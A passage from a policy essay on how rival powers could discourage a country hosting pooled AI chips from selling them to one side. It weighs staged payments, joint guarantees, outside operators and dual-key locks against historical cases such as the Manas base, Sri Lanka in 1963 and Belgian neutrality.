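The money may not help the country, either. Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found in *Selling Out on the UN Security Council* that council members' economies shrank by 3.5 percent relative to those of other countries over their two-year terms and the two years after. According to the political science site Good Authority, members also became less democratic, and the harm was worst in countries that weren't already democracies. This would make sense if rulers were selling something for their own benefit, though the comparison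 can't prove it.

Votes on the UN Security Council are only weakly comparable to hosting a data center. Each temporary member has very little power alone, and a government can vote with Washington one month and against it the next. The research is therefore better evidence of how great powers pay than of how much they would pay for chips. Dreher and colleagues found that the United States paid friendly countries directly but used international lenders to pay less friendly ones, where American voters might have objected. A patron could similarly hide a payment for chips in a development loan or the funding for a dam. Inspectors who counted only chips would miss it, so the host should also have to publish its large loans and contracts.

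### Spreading payments over time

If the rivals defer the host's payments, the host always has future payments to lose. Thomas and Worrall show that an investor does best by starting small, delaying the host's share and investing more as the promised payments come closer. For pooled chips, this would mean sending a few thousand first and most of them only after the host has behaved well for years.

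The Manas case supports paying in installments, since Russia could still withhold $1.7 billion when Bakiyev changed his mind. But stopping all payments at once can backfire. The United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka in 1963 because Sri Lanka had nationalized American companies' petrol stations and depots without promptly agreeing on compensation. The Sri Lankan government then nationalized almost all the remaining foreign ones, because it had no more aid to lose. The rivals should therefore cut payments in steps, so that the host still has some to lose. Later installments also do little to restrain a ruler who expects to be gone before they arrive.

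### Guarantees from both rivals

If each rival promised to punish a hand-over to the other, p, the chance of punishment, would rise. In the invented example, raising p from 50 to 90 percent lifts the threshold from $70 billion to $86 billion, which is not nearly enough on its own. A guarantee could do more by making the patron's threats less believable and so reducing s.

Belgium offers evidence both for and against relying on guarantees. Britain's promise to defend it held in 1870, but in 1914 Germany invaded despite having inherited Prussia's promise to protect Belgian neutrality. If the United States and China both guaranteed a chip host, one of them would be the country most likely to break the guarantee.

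### Relying on outside operators

Thomas and Worrall mention that companies also protect themselves by using technology that is difficult to run without outside help. The UAE's AI project has some of this protection. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes the recent Gulf agreements as pairing local money with American technology and expertise, which the Americans could withdraw. Workers at the Zaporizhzhia plant likewise made it harder to restart by refusing Russian contracts.

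Outside operators can keep a host from using the chips itself, but they hardly reduce what a patron would pay for them. Nexperia's Chinese operations recovered without the Dutch side, and a patron with its own AI engineers would adapt even faster.

Locks that needed a code from each rival would lower that price. In the invented example, a patron that valued working chips at $300 billion would bid less than the host's $70 billion threshold only if it put its chance of breaking the locks below 23 percent (70 ÷ 300). The patron's own engineers would have to be convinced that the locks would probably hold, and they would know better than anyone else whether they could break them.
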